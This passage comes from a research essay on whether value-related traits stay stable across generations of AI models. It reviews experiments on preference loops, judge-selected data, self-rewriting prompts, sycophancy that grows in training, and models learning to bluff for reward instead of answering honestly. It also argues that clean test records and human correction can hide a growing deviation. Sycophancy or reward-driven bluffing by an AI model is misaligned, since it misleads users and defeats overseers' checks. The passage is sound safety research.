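A one-number model, much simpler than the experiment, shows why the starting point matters. Let y be a generation's deviation from the initial model. The preferred and rejected answers differ roughly in proportion to y, so suppose that training on them moves the next generation by k·y in the same direction. If training starts from the predecessor, then

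y(n+1) = y(n) + k·y(n) = (1 + k)·y(n)

If it starts from the initial model, then

y(n+1) = k·y(n)

For k = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.3 with inherited weights and 0.3 with restarts. Continual training amplifies a deviation for any positive k. With restarts, the deviation grows only if one generation's training more than reproduces it, which requires k above 1. This fits the one exception that Roe and colleagues found, where the trait rose despite restarts when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset. It stopped rising after the second generation.

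Inheriting weights was not enough to make traits grow reliably. When Roe and colleagues let one model keep training on its own documents, without any rejected answers, they found no significant amplification. The multiplier stays near 1 with imitation alone, as it does with plain copying.

Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of from the initial model. Under the same simplification, each change is then k times the previous one. If k is below 1, the growth eventually levels off, but the total change is 1/(1 − k) times the first change, or ten times for k = 0.9. With restarts, the same k would make the trait fade by 10% per generation. So a value of k just below 1 could produce both the growth and the fading.

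This is the clearest evidence for a multiplier above 1 in a loop with several generations. It also includes something like a quiet period, since the early generations scored about the same as the initial model and the trait became visible only later. Roe and colleagues point out that two generations with nearly equal trait scores can still differ in ways that affect training.

Apart from sampling noise, the initial model is a fixed point of this loop, because a generation identical to it would write the same kinds of answers as those it rejects. But the experiment did not test whether deviations from the initial model shrink in any direction. If they shrink in none, the initial model is a repelling point rather than a saddle.

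### When a judge selects the training data

Developers can also let a model choose which answers are used for training. In a five-week project from July 2026, a researcher trained two small open models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait again on new prompts, scoring it from 0 to 1.

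Two measurements, spread and agreement, predicted most of the change. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. Their product estimates how much higher the kept answers score, on average, than all the candidates. For example, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers would average 0.15 higher, and the next model should move to about their level.

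Across 340 rounds, the average of the kept answers predicted the next model's value with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

Under the same procedure, a slight bias in the judge is enough to make a trait grow. Suppose a trait is so rare that at most one of the six candidates has it, and the judge keeps that candidate with probability q. When one candidate has the trait, its share is 1/6 among the candidates and q/2 on average among the two kept answers, so selection multiplies the share by 3q. A judge that is indifferent to the trait keeps that candidate a third of the time, which gives a multiplier of 1. If the judge keeps it 43% of the time instead, the multiplier is about 1.3.

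In most runs the value moved mainly in the first rounds and then levelled off, but it was not always stable after that. In one run it stopped moving because the candidates had become nearly identical, so the judge had nothing to choose between. Adding answers from the original base model restored the spread, and the value started to move again. In another run the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and a judge that always chose the least risky answers reversed the climb.

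In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, the trait grew in some and faded in others. The judge's agreement with a value depends on which candidates it compares, and every round of training changes the candidates. If a judge disfavours a trait while it is rare but favours it once it is common, there is an unstable level in between, and small random differences near that level would decide the outcome. This would explain the result, but the agreement could also have drifted at random, regardless of the trait's level, and a few short runs are not enough to tell which happened.

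### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from four companies rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Depending on the run, the model was told to make itself happier, make itself better, or do whatever it liked. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and Stroganov extended one to 101.

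Whether a run ended depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared they were finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs. In the happiness runs, Gemini 3 Pro kept inventing personas, each of which criticised the one before. In one of these runs, it returned to the same few personas, such as a weaver, a gardener and a prism, every four or five rounds. A lineage that cycles like this never settles, although its average over many generations would look steady.

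The models' stated core values were more stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on. No model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. The wording changed more, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of four groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared after appearing in an earlier version. But a model may still hold a value after dropping the words for it. In one Claude Sonnet run, the model cut its prompt from 269 words to 8, and its own tests showed no loss of ability between the 50-word version and the 8-word one.

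Stroganov sees evidence of attractors in the final prompts. Two prompts by the same model shared more value words than two by different models, with an average overlap of 0.59 against 0.48 (1 would mean identical sets). But the rewriting never changed the models' weights. In the map a·x(n) + b, the weights belong to the constant b, so they could make a model's final prompts similar even if no version depended on the previous one. The final prompts of every model tested were closer to the values it stated without any rewriting than to those of other models, which supports this explanation.

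The study also measures the wording of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour. Stroganov used a blinded judge to compare answers written under old and new prompts. For GPT-4o, the judge had no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, although about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were new. GPT-5.1's answers got worse in 8 comparisons and better in 3, which the model had not detected. Value words can therefore stay stable while behaviour either stays the same or slowly gets worse.

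### How traits spread within a training run

Other experiments follow a trait through a single training run. They measure change per training step, and one generation can include hundreds or thousands of steps. A trait that grows by 0.26% per step grows by about 30% in 100 steps. Whether that growth becomes part of a multiplier between generations depends on how much of it the successor inherits.

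The Price equation, which the previous section used for selection, describes the change in one step exactly. Let s be the strength of a trait in an answer. Let w be the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If s′ is the strength that the same answer has after the step, the new average of the trait is E[w·s′], where E means the average over the old model's answers. The change is

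E[w·s′] − E[s] = (E[w·s] − E[s]) + E[w·(s′ − s)]

Because the new probabilities must add up to 1, the average of w is 1, so the bracket is the covariance of w and s:

change in trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w·(s′ − s)]

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. The other term measures any change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever model wrote it.

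*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation on sycophancy. A model with half a billion parameters solved arithmetic problems with four possible answers, each shown with another person's suggestion. Training rewarded only correct answers. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models whose suggestions had been right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, ignored them. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion always decides the answer.

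This threshold is in the training conditions, not the starting values, because the accuracy of the suggestions determined whether following them helped.

The equation worked almost as well for 15 features of another model's internal activity, with a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured changes. The features that changed mostly did so in the first three to five of 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards. The equation needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can account for a change but not forecast it.

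### Forecasting which behaviours will grow

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company's first open-weight model, attempts a forecast. It starts from a model that has learned from example answers but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour, and let g be its advantage, the amount by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. The log-odds L of the behaviour then change at the rate

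dL/dt ≈ 2c·g·π·(1 − π)

where c is a constant that Reflection fitted on one run and reused for others. Behaviours with a positive g grow, those with a negative g shrink, and those with g near zero stay as common as they were.

Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for rewards predicted how much each part of the reward would improve, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler predictor, based on the starting model's best result in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation also correctly predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink when Reflection changed the reward. Reflection used such forecasts to reduce habits like unnecessary formatting.

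These successes do not extend easily to very rare behaviours. The equation has the same form as the flat growth law for softmax training described earlier, so a rare behaviour can appear not to change even if it has an advantage. At the same g, the log-odds of a behaviour in 0.1% of answers rise about 90 times more slowly than those of a behaviour in 10%. Reflection measures g on a few dozen groups of answers, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear in any of them.

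Reflection also found that two models with the same score can develop differently. It made the reasoning in some example conversations more concise. Training on these examples did not change the model's conversation score before reinforcement learning. But the model then improved much faster than one trained on the original examples under the same reinforcement learning, so the edits had changed something that the score did not capture.

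### A race between honesty and bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of runs that start alike and end differently. Its main experiments use a 3-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model receives a reward b for answering that the goal follows, even without a valid proof, but it receives a reward r for answering that the goal does not follow only if a checker accepts its evidence.

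When the goal does not follow, the model can bluff and earn b for certain, or try to demonstrate the truth. If it succeeds with probability p, trying earns p·r on average, so training should favour honesty when the ratio p·r/b is above 1. Honesty here means the share of such puzzles on which the model gives the true verdict. The table shows the results for the easier puzzles, with p measured before training.

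| Ratio p·r/b | Honesty during training | Outcome after 100 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | falls | every run collapses, to 3% or less |
| 0.93 | falls | one of two runs recovers |
| 0.95 | falls to 6–48% | all four runs recover, to 68–85% |
| 1.07 and 1.25 | falls from 99% to 84–94% | every run recovers, to 94–98% |
| 1.6 to 3.0 | stays at 97–100% | every run stays honest |

Runs slightly below a ratio of 1 can recover because the model gets better with practice. As long as it still attempts honest answers, the checker rewards the successful ones and the model's success rate rises. If the rate rises enough before bluffs replace the attempts, the run recovers. To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the starting model would have succeeded, so improving no longer increased the reward. In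 nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between.

The dip above a ratio of 1 has another cause. The model quickly learns to say that the goal follows on puzzles where it does, and this habit carries over to puzzles where it does not. The effect fades as the model settles on the right answer to puzzles where the goal follows. Someone who observed only the first 20 steps at a ratio of 1.07 would see honesty fall and might conclude that it was unstable, although it later recovered.

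At a ratio of 0.93, the two runs had similar honesty and success rates through step 30, and the one that eventually recovered fell further at first. Bottman and Oblomkov built a model of the race in which the only randomness comes from sampling the training batches. In that model, each run had a chance of between 15% and 59% of recovering within 100 steps, so the outcome in this narrow range depends on chance.

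Two models were trained on harder puzzles under identical rewards. One had previously trained with rewards only for verified answers, which had raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. At the start both were about equally honest, at 96.5% with the extra training and 94.2% without. After 160 steps, the three runs with the extra training were 78–82% honest and the three without were 20–47%. Testing only honesty at the start would hardly have distinguished the models, because much of the relevant difference was in how well they could support honest answers.

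These runs have several features of a saddle: two very different outcomes, a narrow boundary between them, and a second component that helps determine which one a run reaches. But they do not stay near a fixed point before they separate, and honesty falls steeply within the first few dozen steps. A model that has stopped attempting honest answers gets no training signal for them, so full collapse is a fixed point at any success rate. Near full collapse, the signal is weak and recovery is slow. On the harder puzzles, honesty in the runs without extra training had fallen to 4–15% by step 40. Their success rates had already passed the level needed for recovery by then, but after another 120 steps honesty had reached only 20–47%. Runs at the boundary may therefore be slow because the signal is weak, even with no ordinary saddle nearby.

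### Has anyone found a saddle?

None of these experiments shows a saddle in a lineage of models. The continual preference loop of Roe and colleagues comes closest, since it has a known fixed point and a trait that grows away from it. Showing that this point is a saddle would also require finding a trait that shrinks toward it in the same loop. The honesty experiments show a boundary between outcomes, but only within one training run, and no fixed point was measured on it.

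The results make it unlikely that traits generally grow when one model learns from another. Imitation gave multipliers near or below 1 in most cases, whereas a systematic preference for the latest model gave multipliers above 1. These loops used small datasets and short conversations, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the largest systems, but the difference between the loops is still a useful guide. A developer that builds each generation on a newly trained base model is closer to the loop with restarts, in which traits mostly did not grow. One that keeps updating the same weights to match users' preferences is closer to the loop in which they grew.

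## How much evidence do many stable generations provide?

No experiment has yet shown whether real lineages pass near saddles, so anyone judging a lineage has to rely largely on its record. If tests find no deviation for N generations in a row, an attractor becomes more probable, but how much more depends heavily on what one assumes about saddles.

Bayes' rule turns those assumptions into a number:

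odds of a saddle after the record = odds before × P(record | saddle) / P(record | attractor)

The odds of a saddle are its probability divided by the probability of an attractor. The fraction on the right is the probability of the record given a saddle divided by its probability given an attractor. Its reciprocal is the Bayes factor in favour of the attractor.

The calculations below start from even odds between an attractor and a saddle, and assume that a lineage near an attractor always produces a clean record. If a lineage near a saddle stays clean for N generations with probability P, the probability of a saddle given that record is then P/(1 + P). This slightly overstates the evidence for an attractor, because noise can push a deviation over the detection floor even near one.

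The numbers are again made up. The detection floor is 0.01, as in the worked example, and the count starts from a generation in which the growing deviation is already below that floor.

### A known growth rate

Suppose observers know that the multiplier in the unstable direction would be 1.3, and think every starting deviation between 0 and 0.01 is equally likely. The lineage is still clean after N generations only if it started below 0.01/1.3ᴺ, so P is 1.3⁻ᴺ. After 10 generations, P is 7.3% and the probability of a saddle has fallen from 50% to 6.8%. After 40 generations, the probability of a saddle is about 0.003%.

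This reasoning fails badly in the made-up lineage, where tests find nothing from generation 7, when the growing deviation is 0.000006, to generation 35. At generation 35, observers would put the probability of a saddle at 0.06%, and one generation later the tests would detect the deviation. Their arithmetic is correct, but they assumed an even spread of starting deviations, which gives a start of 0.000006 or less a probability of only 0.06%, so they had nearly ruled out the true history before they looked at the record.

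Without noise, the initial deviation determines all later ones, so forty clean results amount to one measurement rather than forty independent pieces of evidence. Together they show that the initial deviation was below 0.01/1.3⁴⁰, or about 0.0000003. Whether this is surprising depends on how probable such a small deviation was beforehand.

### Starts of any order of magnitude

Observers might instead consider every order of magnitude equally probable, so that a start between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹¹ is as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. If the possible starts run from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻², they cover ten factors of ten. A generation of 30% growth uses up log₁₀(1.3), or 0.114, of one factor. Hence

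P = 1 − 0.0114·N

After 10 generations P is 89% and the probability of a saddle is 47%. After 40 generations it is still 35%.

The lower limit of 10⁻¹² is arbitrary, but it affects the results. With that limit, 88 clean generations rule out a saddle, because even the smallest permitted starting value would have become detectable by then. Reducing the limit to 10⁻²⁴ raises the probability of a saddle after 40 generations from 35% to 44%.

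Developers probably could not produce such small starting deviations on purpose. They might tune a model towards the stable manifold, but their tests cannot distinguish a deviation of 0.001 from one of 10⁻¹², so they would have no reason to continue once the deviation fell below 0.01. Its exact final value would depend on luck, which is closer to the even spread in the previous calculation.

A better justification is that the unstable direction may once have been stable. Suppose deviations in that direction halved every generation until a change in training made them grow, and nobody knows how long the halving lasted. If any number of generations from 0 to 33 is equally likely, the size of the deviation when growth begins is spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale over ten factors of ten, because each halving lowers its logarithm by the same amount. A long stay near an earlier saddle could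 have the same effect.

Transmission noise undermines this justification, because halving cannot make a deviation much smaller than the noise. With noise of 0.0001 in the unstable direction and the same spread of starts, P after 40 generations falls from 54% to about 0.15%, which lowers the probability of a saddle from 35% to about 0.15%. In a long record, noise brings back the rapid decline of the first calculation, because the remaining lineages are spread almost evenly around the unstable point, as Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai showed.

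Keeping the probability of a saddle at 35% requires believing that almost no noise reaches the unstable direction. For many traits this is implausible. If a trait appears in half of a model's answers, a successor that learns from 10,000 randomly sampled answers gets the share wrong by about half a percentage point. Reducing that error to 10⁻¹² would take more than 10²³ answers. A trait that avoids this sampling error, perhaps because every generation copies it from a written rule, could be an exception.

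### An unknown growth rate

Usually nobody would know the multiplier either. Suppose the start is 0.0001, roughly what the noise above would produce, and the logarithm of the multiplier is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so that the multiplier is between 1 and 1.65. To become detectable, the deviation must grow a hundredfold. The lineage is still clean after N generations only if the logarithm of its multiplier is below ln(100)/N, or 4.6/N. For N of 10 or more,

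P = (4.6/N) / 0.5 = 9.2/N

The probability of a saddle is 48% after 10 stable generations, 19% after 40 and 8% after 100. It falls slowly because a long record rules out only saddles where deviations grow quickly.

The remaining saddle lineages also have better prospects. If a saddle lineage has lasted N generations, the probability that it lasts at least M more is

N / (N + M)

A lineage that has gone N generations without a detection therefore has an even chance of lasting another N, and one chance in ten of lasting another 9N. After 40 clean generations, the chance of a detection in the next one is 1/41, or 2.4%. Even so, the deviation in each lineage keeps growing, which brings the lineage closer to detection with every generation.

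The table compares these assumptions and adds a fourth, which combines an even spread of starts with an unknown growth rate. The last column gives the chance of a detection in the next 40 generations after 40 clean ones, taking both hypotheses into account.

| Assumption about a saddle | Probability of a saddle after 10 | After 40 | After 100 | Detection in the next 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start evenly spread below 0.01, multiplier 1.3 | 6.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0.003% |
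| Start evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, multiplier 1.3 | 47% | 35% | 0 | 30% |
| Start 0.0001, multiplier unknown | 48% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| Start evenly spread below 0.01, multiplier unknown | 17% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

After the same 40 clean generations, the remaining danger can be 30% or almost zero. To determine which row is right, we need to know the noise, the likely starting points and the likely growth rates, because more generations of the same kind would not settle it.

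The initial odds matter as well. With a start of 0.0001 and an unknown multiplier, 40 clean generations give a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of the attractor. Someone who initially thought a saddle was 10% likely would lower that to 2.5%. Someone who started at 90%, perhaps because of the arguments about selection and power-seeking, would lower it only to 67%.

### More than one unstable direction

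A lineage with several unstable directions stays clean only if its deviation in every direction stays below the floor. If the starting deviations are independent, the probabilities for each direction multiply. For example, with evenly spread starting deviations and a multiplier of 1.3 in each direction, P after 10 generations is 7.3% for one direction and 0.5% for two.

The effect is also large when the multipliers are unknown and independent. After 40 clean generations, the probability of a saddle with one unstable direction is 19%, compared with 5% for two and 0.06% for five. A lineage with two unstable directions that has lasted N generations has a one in four chance of lasting another N, compared with one in two for a lineage with one. A long record is therefore much stronger evidence against many unstable directions than against one, which agrees with Bakhtin and Chen's result for noisy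 processes.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because a single cause could make all the starts small. If a period of stability had shrunk five deviations to the same tiny size and they then grew at the same rate, all five would become detectable in the same generation. Counting five directions instead of one would then not change P. The multipliers could also be related. For example, they might all be close to 1 if they all depend on how strongly training favours the latest model over an older one.

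### Which saddles a long record excludes

If the starting value was at least d, N clean generations rule out every constant multiplier above (0.01/d)^(1/N). The table gives this limit for three values of d.

| Clean generations | Start at least 0.0001 | Start at least 0.000001 | Start at least 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 40 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
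| 400 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Twenty clean generations rule out a multiplier of 1.3 if noise keeps the starting value above 0.0001, but not if that value could be as small as 0.000001, as in the worked example.

A record of ordinary length barely changes the probability that a deviation is growing very slowly. With a multiplier of 1.02, a deviation of 0.0001 takes 233 generations to become detectable. Flat unstable points, where growth almost stops when the deviation is small, can go undetected in far longer records if there is little noise. A record has no effect on the probability of growth in a direction that no test covers, because a lineage with such growth produces the same test results as one at an attractor.

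The calculations also assume that the multipliers stay the same. If a fixed point was an attractor for 30 generations and then became unstable, the clean results from those 30 generations are evidence only that it used to be stable.

### Lessons from software reliability

Engineers have long faced a similar question about software that has never failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its applications so far. They treat each application as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success. If every value of that probability was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next application succeeds is

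(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives an 86% probability that the next application will succeed after five successes in a row, and 98% after 40. After n successes, the probability that the next m applications all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 40 successes the chance of another 40 is only 51%. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

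For a single program they assume that failures occur at a constant rate λ. The program then runs for a time t without failing with probability e^(−λt). If all values of λ were equally plausible at the start and the program has already run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for at least another t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for another billion. In another example, the program has run for 1,000 hours, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. Under one set of initial beliefs that leads to this conclusion, the observer already thought, before any testing, that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test contributed very little.

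This is the same formula as N/(N + M) for a saddle with an unknown multiplier. Averaging over possible failure rates and averaging over possible multipliers give similar results, but the individual systems differ in their hazard, the probability of failing in the next period after not having failed so far. In the software model each program's hazard is constant, so a long run without failure is evidence that the hazard is low and will stay low. A noiseless saddle lineage has no chance of detection for many generations and is then certain to be detected, and its good record does not postpone its escape.

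If starting values are spread evenly below the floor and the multiplier is known, the hazard is constant. At a multiplier of 1.3, it is 23% per generation, the same as in a long noisy stay. If the starting values are instead spread evenly on a log scale over ten orders of magnitude, the hazard at the same multiplier rises from 1.1% in the first generation to 2.1% after 40 clean generations and 5.6% after 70.

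Adding up short records is also misleading if the hazard is rising. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that testers should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing more copies can substitute for testing longer in this way only if the hazard is constant. If the probability of failure changed over time, Butler and Finelli note, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which would take even more testing.

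Suppose 1,000 lineages all start 0.000001 from a saddle in the unstable direction, with a multiplier of 1.3 and no noise. After 35 generations, they have produced 35,000 clean results. Laplace's rule, applied to these results as if they were independent trials, would put the chance of a detection in the next trial at about 1 in 35,000, but in the next generation the tests detect a deviation in all 1,000 lineages.

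Littlewood and Strigini also discuss products that improve in small steps. If each new design changes little and stays in use long enough to build a convincing record, engineers can trust the series more than any one test would justify. They warn that this works only when the effects of a change are simple and well understood. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another, and in some large programs a repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Near a saddle, small changes are a problem because they all point in the same direction and add up.

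### How bad could the answer be?

When the choice of prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the record) matters so much, an assessor can look for the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic answer.

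The method is easiest to follow with the breakdown that Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, used for software that may or may not be perfect:

P(no failure) = P(perfect) + P(faulty, but no failure yet)

The probability that software is perfect is a lower limit on the probability that it will survive any length of time without failing. A 90% probability of perfection therefore guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failures over any number of flights. By contrast, at a failure rate of one in ten million per flight, a fleet that makes 3.6 million flights has only a 70% chance of never failing. For lineages, an attractor corresponds to perfect software and a saddle to faulty software.

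Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, applied the worst-case method to such software. Suppose it has a 50% probability of being perfect and has just met N demands without failing. Let x be the probability that a faulty version would have done so. If the demands are independent and the failure rate is constant, a faulty version would meet 2N demands with probability x². The probability of N more successes is therefore

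(1 + x²) / (1 + x)

This expression has a minimum of 83%, at x = 0.41. So the software has at least an 83% chance of lasting as long again, however badly the assessor may have misjudged the failure rate.

No such guarantee exists for a saddle, because the hazard can rise and the probability of lasting 2N generations need not be x². If every possible saddle lineage would escape between generation N and generation 2N, then x is 1 and the probability of lasting 2N generations is 0. The record then leaves the odds between an attractor and a saddle even, and the chance of another N clean generations is only 50%. In general, the chance in this worst case equals the initial probability of an attractor, so the record provides no reassurance.

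Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that a prior can look pessimistic and still produce an optimistic conclusion. If we assume that faulty software would fail at almost every demand, a single success is nearly enough to prove that the software is perfect. Similarly, a short clean record almost rules out fast-growing saddles, even though they sound dangerous. The most worrying assumption for the next N generations is a saddle slow enough to fit the record so far but fast enough for values to leave it soon. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, conclude more generally that no prior is conservative for every purpose, because whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. The worst case for a forecast of 10 generations can therefore differ from the worst case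 for 100.

Still, it would be strange to believe before seeing the record that every saddle lineage escapes just after the present generation. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, face the same problem when they ask how far failure-free tests can raise the probability that software is perfect. In one of their examples, the assessor gives perfection a probability of 50% and is 99% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. In the worst case, almost all the remaining probability is on failure rates too close to zero for tests to distinguish from perfection, so 1,000 successful tests raise the probability of perfection only to 50.3%, and no number can raise it above 50.5%.

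The worst case improves if the assessor can exclude some priors in advance. Zhao and colleagues argue that probability should usually not be concentrated on one particular non-zero failure rate, and illustrate this with smooth, single-peaked distributions. With these, the lowest probability of perfection they found in the same example rises to 56% after 1,000 successful tests, 78% after 10,000 and 96% after 100,000. An assessor who could exclude all failure rates between zero and one in 1,000, and gave even odds to perfection and the remaining failure rates, would reach 99.995% after 10,000 tests, but Zhao and colleagues do not consider that belief reasonable.

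A smooth spread of multipliers does something similar for lineages, which is why the probability of a saddle in the earlier calculation kept falling, from 48% to 19% to 8%. But if some saddle lineages would stay clean practically forever, the probability must level off above zero. Suppose these lineages make up 5% of the initial probability of a saddle, because their growth is extremely slow or lies in a direction no test covers. Starting from even odds, the probability of a saddle never falls below 4.8%, however long the record.

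Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the reliability debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the tests themselves then matter more.

When test results depend on one another, further failure-free tests can eventually lower one's confidence that a system is reliable enough. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that this happens without enough initial confidence in the system, using a model in which one failure can make the next more likely.

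A made-up example shows how this can happen. One program fails in 10% of its runs, but its failures come in long bursts because a failure is followed by another 99.9% of the time. A second program fails in 0.1% of its runs, and its failures are independent. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is 81% for the bursty program and 37% for the other. Seeing such a streak therefore roughly doubles the odds that the program is the bursty one, even though it fails 100 times as often overall.

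Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative estimates. In a lineage, the departure is not small, because each generation inherits its values from the one before.

### Records that exist only because nothing failed

We have assumed so far that observers would see the record whether or not it was clean. In practice, developers may withdraw a lineage after a detection and present only those that remain clean.

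Suppose the developers start 1,000 lineages with the same training method, so that either all of them are near attractors or all are near saddles. Assume again an even spread of starts and a multiplier of 1.3. If the lineages are near saddles, about 73 are still clean after 10 generations, so the developers are certain to have one to present. An outsider who sees only that one learns nothing from its record, and the odds remain even. After 40 generations, the chance that at least one saddle lineage is still clean is 2.7%. If the outsider is shown a clean lineage at that point, the probability that it is near a saddle is also about 2.7%, nearly a thousand times higher than if the outsider had chosen the lineage in advance.

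The outsider could avoid this problem by asking how many lineages the developers started and how many they withdrew. If attractors always give clean records, a single withdrawal would prove that the method leads to saddles.

Selection does less harm if the lineages differ. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 are near attractors and 500 are near saddles. After 10 generations, all 500 attractor lineages and about 36 saddle lineages remain. A lineage picked at random from these has a 6.8% chance of being near a saddle, the same as without selection.

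A more extreme kind of selection would arise if a failure left nobody to examine the record. Every observer would then find that no failure had happened, whether the lineage was near an attractor or a saddle. It is debatable whether the absence of failure would still be evidence for an attractor. One argument is that it would not, because no observer could have seen anything else. Another is that it would, because observers were less likely to exist if the lineage was near a saddle.

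Even on the stricter view, a clean record is some evidence against a saddle. The tests detect a deviation at 0.01 and failure comes only at 0.1, so observers could have existed and seen a warning before failure. With an even spread of starts and a multiplier of 1.3, a tenth of the saddle lineages that have not failed after 10 generations are still undetected, and the fraction is the same after 40 or 100 generations. The probability of a saddle therefore falls from 50% to 9% and stays there. With a start of 0.0001 and an unknown multiplier, two thirds of the saddle lineages that have not failed are undetected, and the probability of a saddle stays at 40% from generation 14 on.

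On this view, more sensitive tests would help, but a longer record would not. If the detection floor were 0.001 instead of 0.01, these probabilities would be 1% for starts evenly spread below the new floor and 25% for a start of 0.0001 with an unknown multiplier.

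## What does a record made under human correction show?

The calculations so far left out human correction of each lineage. No real line of AI models has developed without it, because developers test their models and train away many of the faults they find. A clean record may therefore mean that the values are stable, or only that people have kept correcting them.

### How correction hides a saddle

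Suppose that people remove a fraction q of the deviation in the unstable direction in every generation. With transmission noise, the rule becomes

y(n+1) = m·(1 − q)·y(n) + s·z(n)

where m is the multiplier without correction and the last term is the noise, as before. The effective multiplier, m(1 − q), is below 1 whenever q is larger than 1 − 1/m. At m = 1.3 this threshold is 0.23, so developers who remove a quarter of the deviation each generation can hold a lineage near a saddle for as long as they like.

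With q = 0.5, the effective multiplier is 0.65. A lineage with a natural multiplier of 0.65 and no correction would produce the same test results, as would one with m = 2.6 and q = 0.75. The results depend only on the product m(1 − q), so a longer record cannot distinguish the three cases.

Observers who don't know q learn only slightly more. If every q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that correction is strong enough to hold a saddle is 1/m, which is 77% at m = 1.3. Even an endless clean record then gives a Bayes factor of only 1.3 in favour of an attractor, so someone who started from even odds would still give a saddle a probability of 43%.

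### When the correction stops

In the made-up lineage with noise of 0.0001 and q = 0.5, the typical deviation in the unstable direction settles at 0.0001/√(1 − 0.65²), or 0.00013. If the correction then ends, this deviation grows by 30% per generation, and new transmission errors add to it. The combined effect is the same as starting from a deviation of 0.00018 with no new errors. The deviation takes about 15 generations to pass the detection floor of 0.01 and about nine more to reach the failure level.

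Whether the record before the hand-over covers ten generations or a thousand doesn't affect how long the system later stays near the saddle point. The deviation settles within the first ten generations, and after that noise replaces whatever correction removes. Without noise, each corrected generation would shrink the deviation further and lengthen the later stay by about 1.6 generations, as in the earlier example of delayed loss of stability.

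Stronger correction doesn't help much either:

| Fraction removed per generation | Effective multiplier | Typical deviation under correction | Generations to the detection floor after correction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.00045 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.00013 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.00010 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00010 | 16 |

A gradual hand-over lets developers watch for trouble as they step back, but the tests may not detect any until after correction has ended. Suppose q falls from 0.5 by 0.02 per generation. Correction becomes too weak at generation 14 and ends at generation 25, when the typical deviation is 0.0014, a seventh of the detection floor. The tests usually find nothing until about generation 33, so the developers would have reduced correction for 25 generations without seeing any harm.

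### What correction has to know

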